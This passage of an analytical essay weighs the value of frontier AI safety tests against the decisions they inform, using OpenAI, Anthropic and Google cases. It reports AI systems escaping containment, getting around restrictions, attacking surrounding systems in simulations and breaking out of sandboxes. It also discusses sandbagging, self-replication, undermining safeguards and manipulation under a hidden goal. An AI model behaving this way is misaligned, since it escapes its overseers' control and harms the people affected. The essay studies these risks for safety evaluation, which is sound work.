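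| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains over models already close to "High" in biology | Safeguards before release at "High" | "High" rating, with safeguards | Mostly |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model found and exploited unknown flaws in major software | None for hacking | Access for selected partners only | Probably not |
| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | Safeguards during development at "Critical" | Paused work, stricter security, more monitoring | In part |
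| New Claude models, November 2026 | Misuse filters fell short of Anthropic's standard | No rule requiring a delay | Six-week delay | Probably not |

The companies chose to announce these decisions and gave their own reasons for them. A worrying result that changed no decision would be much less likely to become public, so these cases can show how results change decisions but not how often they do.

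### Safeguards the companies had already planned

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy required these safeguards for any model that had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training make weapons, or that the company had not yet found to be far enough below it. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

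Those results probably didn't change the decision. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would have the safeguards, even if tests had not yet shown a need for them. It wanted to be ready early and to start finding faults in the safeguards. Sonnet 3.7 had also improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, which contributed to this decision.

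The tests probably made more difference to the decision about the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Without evidence that it was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required the stronger safeguards for it too.

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* predicted that coming models would reach the "High" level, at which they could give novices meaningful help to create biological or chemical threats. To prepare, the company had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3 and other models below that level.

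A month later, OpenAI gave its first "High" biological rating to ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out long tasks. The results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) were mixed:

- On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the model answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.
- On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier models.
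- It scored below the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols.
- Seven outside experts thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but some of its mistakes could have set back a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model qualified as "High". It reasoned that several small gains could together take a model over the threshold, even if none looked important alone. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had activated the safeguards anyway. These included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. Weaker models already had similar protections, so OpenAI would probably have used most of them whatever the tests found.

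The "High" rating then became the default. OpenAI gave the same explanation when it treated GPT-5 as "High", and it later treated GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as "High" too. Another test of whether a model can help novices is now unlikely to change whether OpenAI applies these safeguards, but it could still help the company decide how strong they need to be.

### Results that changed a release without a rule

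Anthropic normally releases its leading models to the public, but it withheld Claude Mythos Preview after finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic states in a footnote to the model's system card that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for hacking.

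This is the best evidence among the five cases that a result changed a release. It also shows that published rules can understate a test's decision relevance. The hacking tests led to a bigger change than the biology tests did, but an evaluator who counted only planned responses would have given them no value for this release.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed new models because of a test of its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited employees' use of a new model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said the delay could be extended in January.

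Anthropic's July 2026 policy required its biological and chemical filters to be at least as robust as its first ones. The policy did not require Anthropic to delay a release until it had better filters, though Anthropic said it would strongly consider pausing to improve safety even where its formal commitments did not apply.

Anthropic had another motive for the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent voluntary actions as a demonstration of principles he wants in law, including controls on the pace of AI development. So Anthropic might have slowed down in some way even if the filters had done well, but a delay specifically to improve them probably depended on the test result. If Anthropic published the filters' scores and the pass mark, outsiders could check in January whether it had met its standard.

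### A rule that led to action within a day

The Astra case is closest to how a safety framework is supposed to work. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

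OpenAI also paused training for two weeks that month, but it later described the pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident in July. The pause would probably have happened without the Astra result.

The result had a clearer effect on the monitoring rules. OpenAI says it requires monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended this requirement to all other tool use because of the possible "Critical" rating. It also applied its strictest security to all work with Astra.

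The Hugging Face incident is an example of the harm a missing test result can lead to. OpenAI did not monitor the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do, according to the company's chief scientist in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A better estimate might have led the company to monitor it.

By September 1, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra met the "Critical" threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a version of the test with 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on that version too, and found two previously unknown flaws along the way. In separate exercises led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected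 operating system.

This extra testing probably had less effect than the original doubt, because the development safeguards were already in place. It was still relevant to deciding who should get access, and OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Tests of Astra's behaviour and safeguards were more relevant to whether OpenAI could release the model at all. In a test of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

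### When the threshold moves

A result can also fail to trigger a response because the company has changed the rule. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold, and a model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts to meet it. Three months later, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help people trying to make these weapons but did not meet the new threshold.

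Anthropic said that the change better reflected the threat it was worried about. There is a good case for this, because almost any capable research assistant could significantly help a team of biologists, so the old wording might have covered models that added little danger. The new wording is also more specific. It describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world.

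But the new threshold is also higher, and Anthropic adopted it when its models may have been close to or past the old one. Critics see this as loosening a rule just as it starts to matter.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research three times in 2026. The previous policy set the threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 24, two weeks after reporting that it had difficulty ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new threshold was AI compressing two years of progress into one.

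In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI.

Suppose progress would have fallen to half its former pace without AI tools, and the tools restore the former pace. AI has then made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic argues that the trend would probably continue in this case rather than accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

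Timing alone can't show whether a rule change is a correction or a loosening. A company often discovers that a rule is too broad only when its models begin to trigger it, which is also when the company has most to gain from weakening it. A similar dispute followed the release of Opus 4, when the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of changing an earlier commitment. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept the commitment, since it was only treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

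It would help if Anthropic published its verdict under both the old and new wording for the first few models after any change. It came close to saying how its models would have fared under the old wording when it acknowledged that they might provide significant help.

Rules can also become stricter as models approach them. After the Astra result, OpenAI said it would revise its safety framework. It had already added monitoring, isolation and a requirement for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

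### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic says it no longer binds itself to its industry-wide recommendations because the overall risk depends on every leading developer. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models.

Anthropic kept two promises to delay, both for models that cross its automated research threshold:

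- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one's safety. If those chances are independent, it has only a 41% chance of getting it for all four. One secretive competitor could release Anthropic from the second promise.

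OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, in the same revision that ended mandatory persuasion tests, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

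The argument for these clauses is strongest when one company's restraint would protect nobody, for example because attackers can freely use an equally capable model without filters. It is weaker when the company's model is more capable than the alternatives, or when its delay might persuade others to slow down. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. It did not invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra.

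### How an uncertain response changes a test's value

In the release example, the test was worth 2.84 units at a prior of 5%, and all of that value came from adding safeguards after a flag. If the developer would add them with probability q, the test is worth 2.84q. A test that costs 1 unit is worth running only if q is above about 35%.

Suppose that, after a flag, there is a 70% chance that the developer keeps its threshold where it is, an 80% chance that it then accepts that the model has crossed the threshold, and a 90% chance that it then acts. The chance that the flag leads to safeguards, q, is the product of these, or about 50%, so the test is worth 1.43.

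But a reliable response isn't enough if the developer would probably have done the same thing anyway. Let b be the chance that it would add the safeguards without a flag. The value of the test is then:

2.84 × (q − b)

A test is worth 0.28 to a developer with a 90% chance of acting on a flag and an 80% chance of acting without one. It is worth 1.56 to a developer with chances of 60% and 5%, even though that developer is less likely to act on a flag. The Opus 4 decision resembles the first case, since Anthropic had both a firm rule for responding to a flag and a plan to act regardless of the result. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had no such rule, but its chance of acting without a flag was probably low, so the tests were valuable.

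Moving a threshold can raise or lower a test's value. Suppose new wording halves the number of safe models that the developer wrongly flags, so the share of safe models it clears rises from 90% to 95%. If the test still catches 80% of dangerous models, its value rises from 2.84 to 3.2. If the new wording also halves the catch rate to 40%, the value falls to 1.4. The dispute over Anthropic's new wording is therefore partly about how many dangerous models it would miss.

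### Stating the response in advance

Announcing before a test which result will trigger which action can make a developer more likely to follow through, because others can then check whether it did.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to report evaluations that could support this. The framework includes preregistration (recording a test's design before running it), but leaves commitments about how to run the test to separate preregistration systems, because evaluators might not adopt a reporting tool that asked for too much new information. Its main categories cover design, execution and reporting, but not what a decision-maker will do with the result. A developer would need to add only a few lines giving the triggering result, the action and a deadline.

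The developer should also specify how it will run the test. Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the results. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. With differences that large, a model could trigger a safeguard in one organisation's test but not in another's.

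OpenAI's monitoring rules are a good example of a complete statement. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rules therefore cover what staff should do when they are unsure, which many capability thresholds don't. A deadline still works only if people meet it, and in the September incident described earlier, OpenAI took hours to stop the job.

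The main objection to fixed rules is that they become outdated, and Anthropic's experience supports it. Its 2023 policy specified some tests in advance, along with how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's abilities and how large the safety buffer should be. The company dropped these details in 2024 after finding that they could become outdated, that preset tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. By then it had already replaced some of the specified tasks with tests it considered better.

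Thresholds can also become outdated. Anthropic originally planned to require stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. It later decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and made that level a signal for more testing instead.

These are good reasons not to fix a test years ahead, but much weaker reasons not to fix the response to next month's test. A developer could choose the test, the pass mark and the response shortly before testing each model, and revise them until the results arrive. If it changed them afterwards, it could publish the verdict under both versions. The stated response should be a minimum, so the developer can do more if a test reveals something unexpected, as it did with Mythos Preview.

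A binding response can also discourage a company from testing. Adding safeguards after a flag would leave the developer that bears only a tenth of the harm about 5.1 units worse off than ignoring the flag. At a prior of 5%, the test flags 13.5% of models, so a developer bound to add safeguards would expect to lose about 0.69 units by testing, even if the test itself is free.

A company that promises to respond to a test result should therefore also promise to run the test, preferably on a schedule that someone else sets. Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let a federal standards centre determine when a pause is warranted. If the centre also controlled the tests and the threshold, a company could not avoid a pause by skipping a test or changing the threshold.

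## How risks without a planned response go untested

Suppose a developer has no plan for what it would do if a test showed that its new model was dangerously good at manipulating people. An evaluator concludes that the result would change nothing, gives the test a value of zero and spends the money on something else. Without the test, nobody gets evidence of the danger, so nobody has a reason to plan a response, and the evaluator skips the test for the next model for the same reason.

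An evaluator can apply the formula correctly every time and still leave a serious risk untested for years because the list of actions is incomplete. If the only action listed is to release the model as it is, the formula gives every test a value of zero. This calculation leaves out the new actions people could invent after they see a result.

### Counting responses that don't exist yet

In the release example, the test was worth 2.84 at a prior of 5% because the developer could add heavy safeguards to a flagged model. If nobody has built those safeguards and the list of actions is fixed, the test is worth nothing. But if there is a 30% chance that a flag would lead someone to build them, the test is worth 0.3 × 2.84, or about 0.85, before subtracting the cost of building them.

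To include that cost, call it K. The test flags 13.5% of models, and using the safeguards on a flagged model cuts the expected loss by 21 units. The value of the test is then:

0.3 × 0.135 × (21 − K)

If the safeguards cost 5 units to create, the test is worth about 0.65. If they cost more than 21, creating them for a single model isn't worthwhile, though a developer can usually reuse them on later models. A delay in building them also lowers the test's value. If the model is in use for a year, the losses are spread evenly over that year and the safeguards take six months to build, the 0.85 drops to about 0.43.

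These values are small, but tests in well-covered domains can be worth less. A developer with a 90% chance of acting on a flag and an 80% chance of acting without one gained only 0.28 from the same test. In a neglected domain, almost nobody will act without a result, so a test can be worth more than that even if the response to a flag is unreliable.

Withholding the model is also an action, but people tend to leave it off the list because it sacrifices so much value. Suppose withholding would lose 40 units of value. One flag raises the chance of danger to 29.6%, so the expected harm from release is 29.6 units and the developer should still release the model. Flags from two independent tests raise the chance to 77%, and the developer should then withhold it. The pair of tests is therefore worth about 1.5 units, even if nobody builds a safeguard.

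### Estimating the chance of a response

The 30% is invented, but a real evaluator could estimate the figure from past cases. Suppose they find ten in which a test gave a worrying result and nobody had planned a response, and a new safeguard followed in three. If they start by assuming that every response rate is equally likely, their estimate is 33%, with a 90% interval from about 14% to 56%. The test in the release example is then worth between 0.4 and 1.6 units, so a test that cost 0.2 units would be worth running anywhere in that range.

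Published cases leave out most results that changed nothing, so they probably overstate how often results lead to change. They may also be a poor guide to risks that a company can't largely handle itself. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview although it had no rule about hacking, and OpenAI built a new monitor after a long-running model kept getting around restrictions. In both cases, the company could solve much of the problem by controlling its own model. A company that found its model could shift an election would depend much more on other people's help.

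The evaluator can also ask the people who might respond what they would do, how much it would cost and how long it would take. Vague answers should lower the estimated chance of a response. A cheap test doesn't require a precise estimate, though. Ignoring the cost of the safeguards, a test that costs 0.1 units is worth running if the chance of a response is above about 3.5%, and it would be hard to argue that the chance is lower for a danger anybody takes seriously.

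### When each responder waits for another

Many parties could respond to manipulation. A developer could train its model to refuse, a social media company could remove accounts, and a legislature could require labels on AI-generated content. Having more possible responders can make a response less likely, because each may hope that another will do the work. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

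Suppose each responder would gain twice the safeguard's cost if anyone created it, and they all decide at the same time without consulting each other. A responder would create the safeguard if it were sure that nobody else would, but not if it were sure that someone else would. In the equilibrium where all responders behave alike, each acts with the probability that makes the others indifferent between acting and not acting, so for any one responder, the chance that all the others do nothing is one half.

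| Possible responders | Chance that each one acts | Chance that anyone acts | Value of the test before the cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 16% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4% | 52% | 1.5 |

The table may be too pessimistic, because real responders can talk to each other and some care about the public as well as themselves. It can also be too optimistic, because nobody will create the safeguard alone if it costs more than any one responder would gain, even when the group would gain many times the cost. In either case, the same test can become more valuable if one organisation agrees beforehand to respond.

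### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, introduced in December 2023, rated persuasion and other tracked risks as low, medium, high or critical. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI expected these levels to help it prepare for growing threats and tailor its safeguards to them. A model would be rated critical for persuasion if it could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI would release a model rated medium, but not one still rated high after safeguards.

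Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached the medium risk level for persuasion by April 2025. OpenAI removed the category that month. It also said it would stop assessing models for this risk before release, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

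- There is a plausible path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Evaluators can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way or at the same scale without advanced AI.
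- People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria but didn't say which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and pointed to its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company would do itself, including restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

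Several critics thought the company was giving up too much. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said the change ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approached it.

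The most detailed reply came from thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought only the last criterion could explain the decision, and he agreed that there is less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can deal with it after it starts. But he argued that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people not to stop it, or convince them that it wasn't very persuasive. The harm could then be irreversible in practice even if a remedy existed in theory.

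This disagreement is about how capable models will become. OpenAI's reasoning makes sense for a model that writes better propaganda, because investigators can find the propaganda and platforms can remove it. Thezvi was worried about a model near the old critical level, and testing earlier models was meant to show whether one was approaching that level.

### The levels that triggered no action

In the same revision, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels for every risk because they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". A model rated medium got the same treatment as one rated low, so distinguishing the two had no value for choosing among a fixed list of actions.

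Distinguishing low from medium could still have helped with the next model. Suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous if its predecessor was at medium and a 2% chance if its predecessor was at low, and that half of all predecessors are at each level. A developer that knows only that the predecessor was below high must use the average, 11%. If it can't test the new model in time, it will always add heavy safeguards, with an expected loss of 8.2. A developer that knows the level can leave them off when the predecessor was at low, which reduces the expected loss to 5.2. The distinction is therefore worth 3 units per model, even though the developer never planned a response to either level.

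Thezvi favored keeping the risk levels because they let people compare models on a scale and ask what might push a medium risk higher. He also acknowledged that any decent model would by then be at least medium, and a rating that every model gets can't help anyone choose between them. OpenAI could have addressed both points by dividing medium into narrower levels.

### What testing followed

OpenAI's later system cards concentrate on the risks it still tracks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, assesses the model's capabilities in the three tracked categories of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model deceives its users, for example about its coding work or a broken search tool. Those tests measure honesty, not persuasiveness. A model that is honest about its code could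 still write effective propaganda for a customer.

OpenAI may have run other tests privately. In 2025 it said it would continue to study the persuasive abilities of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. But without published scores, outsiders can't tell whether its models have moved closer to the old high level since then.

### The return of the category through law

Harmful manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the framework explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's law and the EU's code of practice. It defines the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples.

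The document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A risk that OpenAI considered too small for the Preparedness Framework could therefore qualify under this document without any new evidence about models.

So far, the written plans have changed more than the testing has. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, while it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks in the document. Those three also have tiers describing increasingly dangerous models, which manipulation lacks. OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with manipulation than testing before release.

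An influence operation may use hundreds of accounts over several weeks, and monitoring can reveal patterns among them that no test of a single conversation would show. But monitoring produces evidence only once people are using the model. If a developer releases a much more persuasive model a month before an election, and investigators need two months to find a campaign that uses it, they will find it after the vote, when closing the accounts can't change the result. A test before release would be most valuable in such cases.

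It was also uncertain whether the law would restore the category. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft of the EU code, which had changed tests for disinformation and threats to democracy from mandatory to something companies could choose to consider.

### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". In the April 2026 edition, the company still called the threshold exploratory but raised the security it recommends for models that reach it (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). The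 stronger security is meant to protect against insiders and non-state attackers, but it wouldn't stop a paying customer from using the model to manipulate people.

The company also paid for large experiments. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy studies, participants rated their view of a policy from 0 to 100, then either read cards arguing for one side or discussed the policy with the model for at least five turns. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of changing the person's view. For one group of participants, they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Afterwards, participants rated the policy again and could sign a petition or give some of their bonus to a fictitious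 campaigning group. The researchers told them at the end that the group wasn't real. Other studies used the same design for investments and health supplements.

The model changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, and made them more willing to sign a petition. When researchers told it to manipulate, 30.3% of its responses on policy contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal. But the extra manipulation did not make it significantly more effective on policy. In the investment studies, the model also persuaded more people to commit money to their choice. The health results were more mixed, and the model with only the hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen views people already held.

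An evaluator who only counted manipulative phrases could therefore misjudge how well a model changes people's minds. Results from one country may not apply to another, since participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The studies don't settle whether Gemini 3 Pro was dangerous. The researchers counted any change of mind as success, including a reasonable response to a good argument. They also could not ethically cause serious harm, so the stakes were a few dollars. Google's threshold doesn't give a number for a "substantial" change, so even with a perfect measurement, people could disagree about whether the model had reached it.

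### How uneven the coverage is

A good measure of coverage would count the tests that each developer ran in each domain over several years and add up their cost. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) allows a much cruder comparison for one model.

| Risk domain | Pages on the model's dangerous abilities | Headings for safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 12 | Coverage and resistance to attack |
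| Cyberattacks | About 7 | Coverage and resistance to attack |
| Harmful manipulation | About 15 | None |

Page counts are a poor guide to effort, since experiments with people take more space to describe than automated tests. Still, Google has clearly given attention to testing manipulation capabilities, and the report has a section on outside testing for all three domains. The gap is in the tests of safeguards. If Google had to decide now whether its protections against manipulation were good enough, it would have a lot of evidence about what the model can do but perhaps very little about how well the protections work.

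Coverage also differs between companies. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists a threshold for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic has one too, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track the risk. OpenAI's decision therefore can't be explained by something that prevents every developer from testing for manipulation.

### Whether the loop explains the gap

The loop is one of several explanations for the lack of persuasion testing at OpenAI, and its simple version fits the case poorly. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a planned response, which was to not release a model that remained at the high level. OpenAI removed the response and the tests together, so the lack of a response can't have been the original reason to stop testing. It may help to explain why published tests have not resumed.

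OpenAI plausibly removed manipulation from its framework because it thought the risk was low. The evidence that models can change opinions is much stronger than the evidence that this could kill thousands of people. Goldman and Kahn also mention research by Cornell and MIT in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, so a persuasive model can also do good. If OpenAI thought manipulation was harmful but not catastrophic, it made sense to remove it from a framework for catastrophes. This would also explain why the risk returned in a document with a lower threshold for harm. However, a company that stops testing for a risk because it seems low also stops collecting the evidence that could show it has risen.

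The lack of good tests also partly explains this. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than weapons or hacking. Akbulut and colleagues agree that methods are limited. Automated tests have to use simulated people, and in their work the model used manipulative techniques more often in simulated conversations than with real participants. Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, which also used simulated targets, was inconclusive for Mythos 5.1.

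But poor tests don't explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of its research categories, which it created partly for risks that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. It included nuclear weapons there, even though it says nobody can fully study that risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI listed a possible response for every research category, and for nuclear weapons it was to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the government. Persuasion got neither a research programme nor a possible response within the framework. This fits the loop, but it also fits OpenAI's stated view that persuasion was mainly a matter for its usage policies and for society.

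Commercial pressure could have contributed, as Etzioni suggested, but he offered no direct evidence, and Google faces similar pressure and tests anyway. Google's experience also shows that a company can begin testing before it has a complete response.

The new legal requirements may make these explanations easier to tell apart. If OpenAI began publishing manipulation tests soon after regulators asked for them, using methods that already existed in 2025, a shortage of good tests would seem a weak explanation for the gap. If it tried such tests and found that they could not distinguish between models, its preference for monitoring would seem much more reasonable.

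## Tests that serve no current decision

When no response to a bad result is planned, an evaluator can still estimate a test's value from the chance that a bad result would lead to a response. That doesn't work for a danger nobody has thought of, because there is no test to assess. Evaluators who devote all their effort to current decisions will find such dangers only by accident, so they have a reason to reserve some effort to look for them.

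Tests that serve no current decision can search for unforeseen risks. They can also record a baseline, a measurement that lets someone detect a change later. For example, OpenAI needs to know how fast its research went in 2024 to apply its thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

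Evaluators usually can't collect a missing human baseline later, because once researchers routinely use AI, it is hard to find a group that works without it. Model baselines are less urgent, because a developer that keeps an old model's weights can run a new test on that model years later. If money is short, evaluators should measure human performance first.

Some effort can also go into improving the tests. In the release example, the test that failed to draw out a model's ability was worth about 1.4 units at a prior of 5%, half as much as the original test. If fixing it took 6 units, the gains would exceed that after five models. OpenAI does some of this work through "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, which check whether its automated tests measure the right thing. A deep dive may change nothing for a model that already has safeguards, but it can correct the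 pass mark for later models.

### Exploring or using what is already known

Statisticians study this trade-off as the bandit problem. A gambler has several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and must choose which to play next. Playing the machine with the best record uses what he already knows. Trying another gives up some expected winnings but may reveal a better machine. A gambler who always plays the current favourite can keep playing a worse machine indefinitely, because he never collects the evidence that would correct his low estimate of a better one.

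Suppose an evaluator can pay for one deep test each quarter for three years, and a new model comes out every quarter. A cybersecurity test is worth 2 units every time. Nobody has tested a second domain. The evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the second domain contains a serious danger, which would make each test there worth 10 units, and a 90% chance that tests there are worth nothing. A test there has an expected value of 1 unit, so an evaluator who always funds the domain with the highest current value will choose cybersecurity all 12 times. The estimate for the second domain will stay at 1 even if the danger is real, because no test is ever run there.

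The table compares this policy with two others, assuming that one test is enough to reveal the danger and that the evaluator then moves all testing there.

| Policy | Total if the second domain is harmless | Total if it is dangerous | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fund the highest current value | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Test the second domain every fourth quarter | 18 | 96 | 25.8 |
| Test the second domain once, in the first quarter | 22 | 120 | 31.8 |

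Looking early does best because it gives the evaluator more time to use the answer. But a harmless domain may become dangerous as models improve. If the second domain starts out harmless and has a 3% chance of becoming dangerous each quarter, a single look in the first quarter gives an expected total of 24.9, barely better than never looking. Looking once every four quarters gives 32.3.

A rough formula gives the best interval between looks. Let c be the cost of a look, h the chance per quarter that the danger appears, and g the gain per quarter from knowing about it. Looking every k quarters costs about c/k per quarter in lost tests and hgk/2 in late discoveries. The sum is smallest when:

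k = √(2c / (hg))

Here c is 2, h is 0.03 and g is 8, so the evaluator should look about once every four quarters and reserve 25% of the budget for it. If a screening test that uses 0.1 units could serve the same purpose, the evaluator should run it about once a quarter, and the budget used for looking would fall from 0.5 units a quarter to about 0.1.

Nobody knows the true value of h for a neglected domain, but because the formula uses its square root, an estimate that is four times too low only doubles the interval. The number of neglected domains matters more. Deep tests of five domains like this one would take more than the whole budget, so most exploration has to use shallower tests.

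Another approach gives each domain a bonus that is larger the less it has been tested. One such rule scores a domain as its estimated value plus √(ln t / n), where t is the total number of tests so far and n is the number in that domain. After 16 cybersecurity tests and one test of the second domain, the scores are 2.42 and 2.68, so the second domain gets the next test despite its lower estimate. If that test leaves the estimate at 1, the domain's score drops to 2.20 and the evaluator returns to cybersecurity. These rules work best when results come quickly. For trials that take a year, a fixed share is simpler, and outsiders can more easily check that the evaluator kept to it.

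### OpenAI's Research Categories

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives some attention to risks that don't meet its criteria for full tracking. The framework calls these Research Categories and lists a potential response for each.

| Research Category | Ability or tendency | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is "High" or "Critical" in a tracked domain |
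| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests than in real conditions | Find a testing method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit on ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself and gaining resources | Start tracking it fully |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging protections | Require safeguards that withstand it if the model is "High" or "Critical" in a tracked domain |
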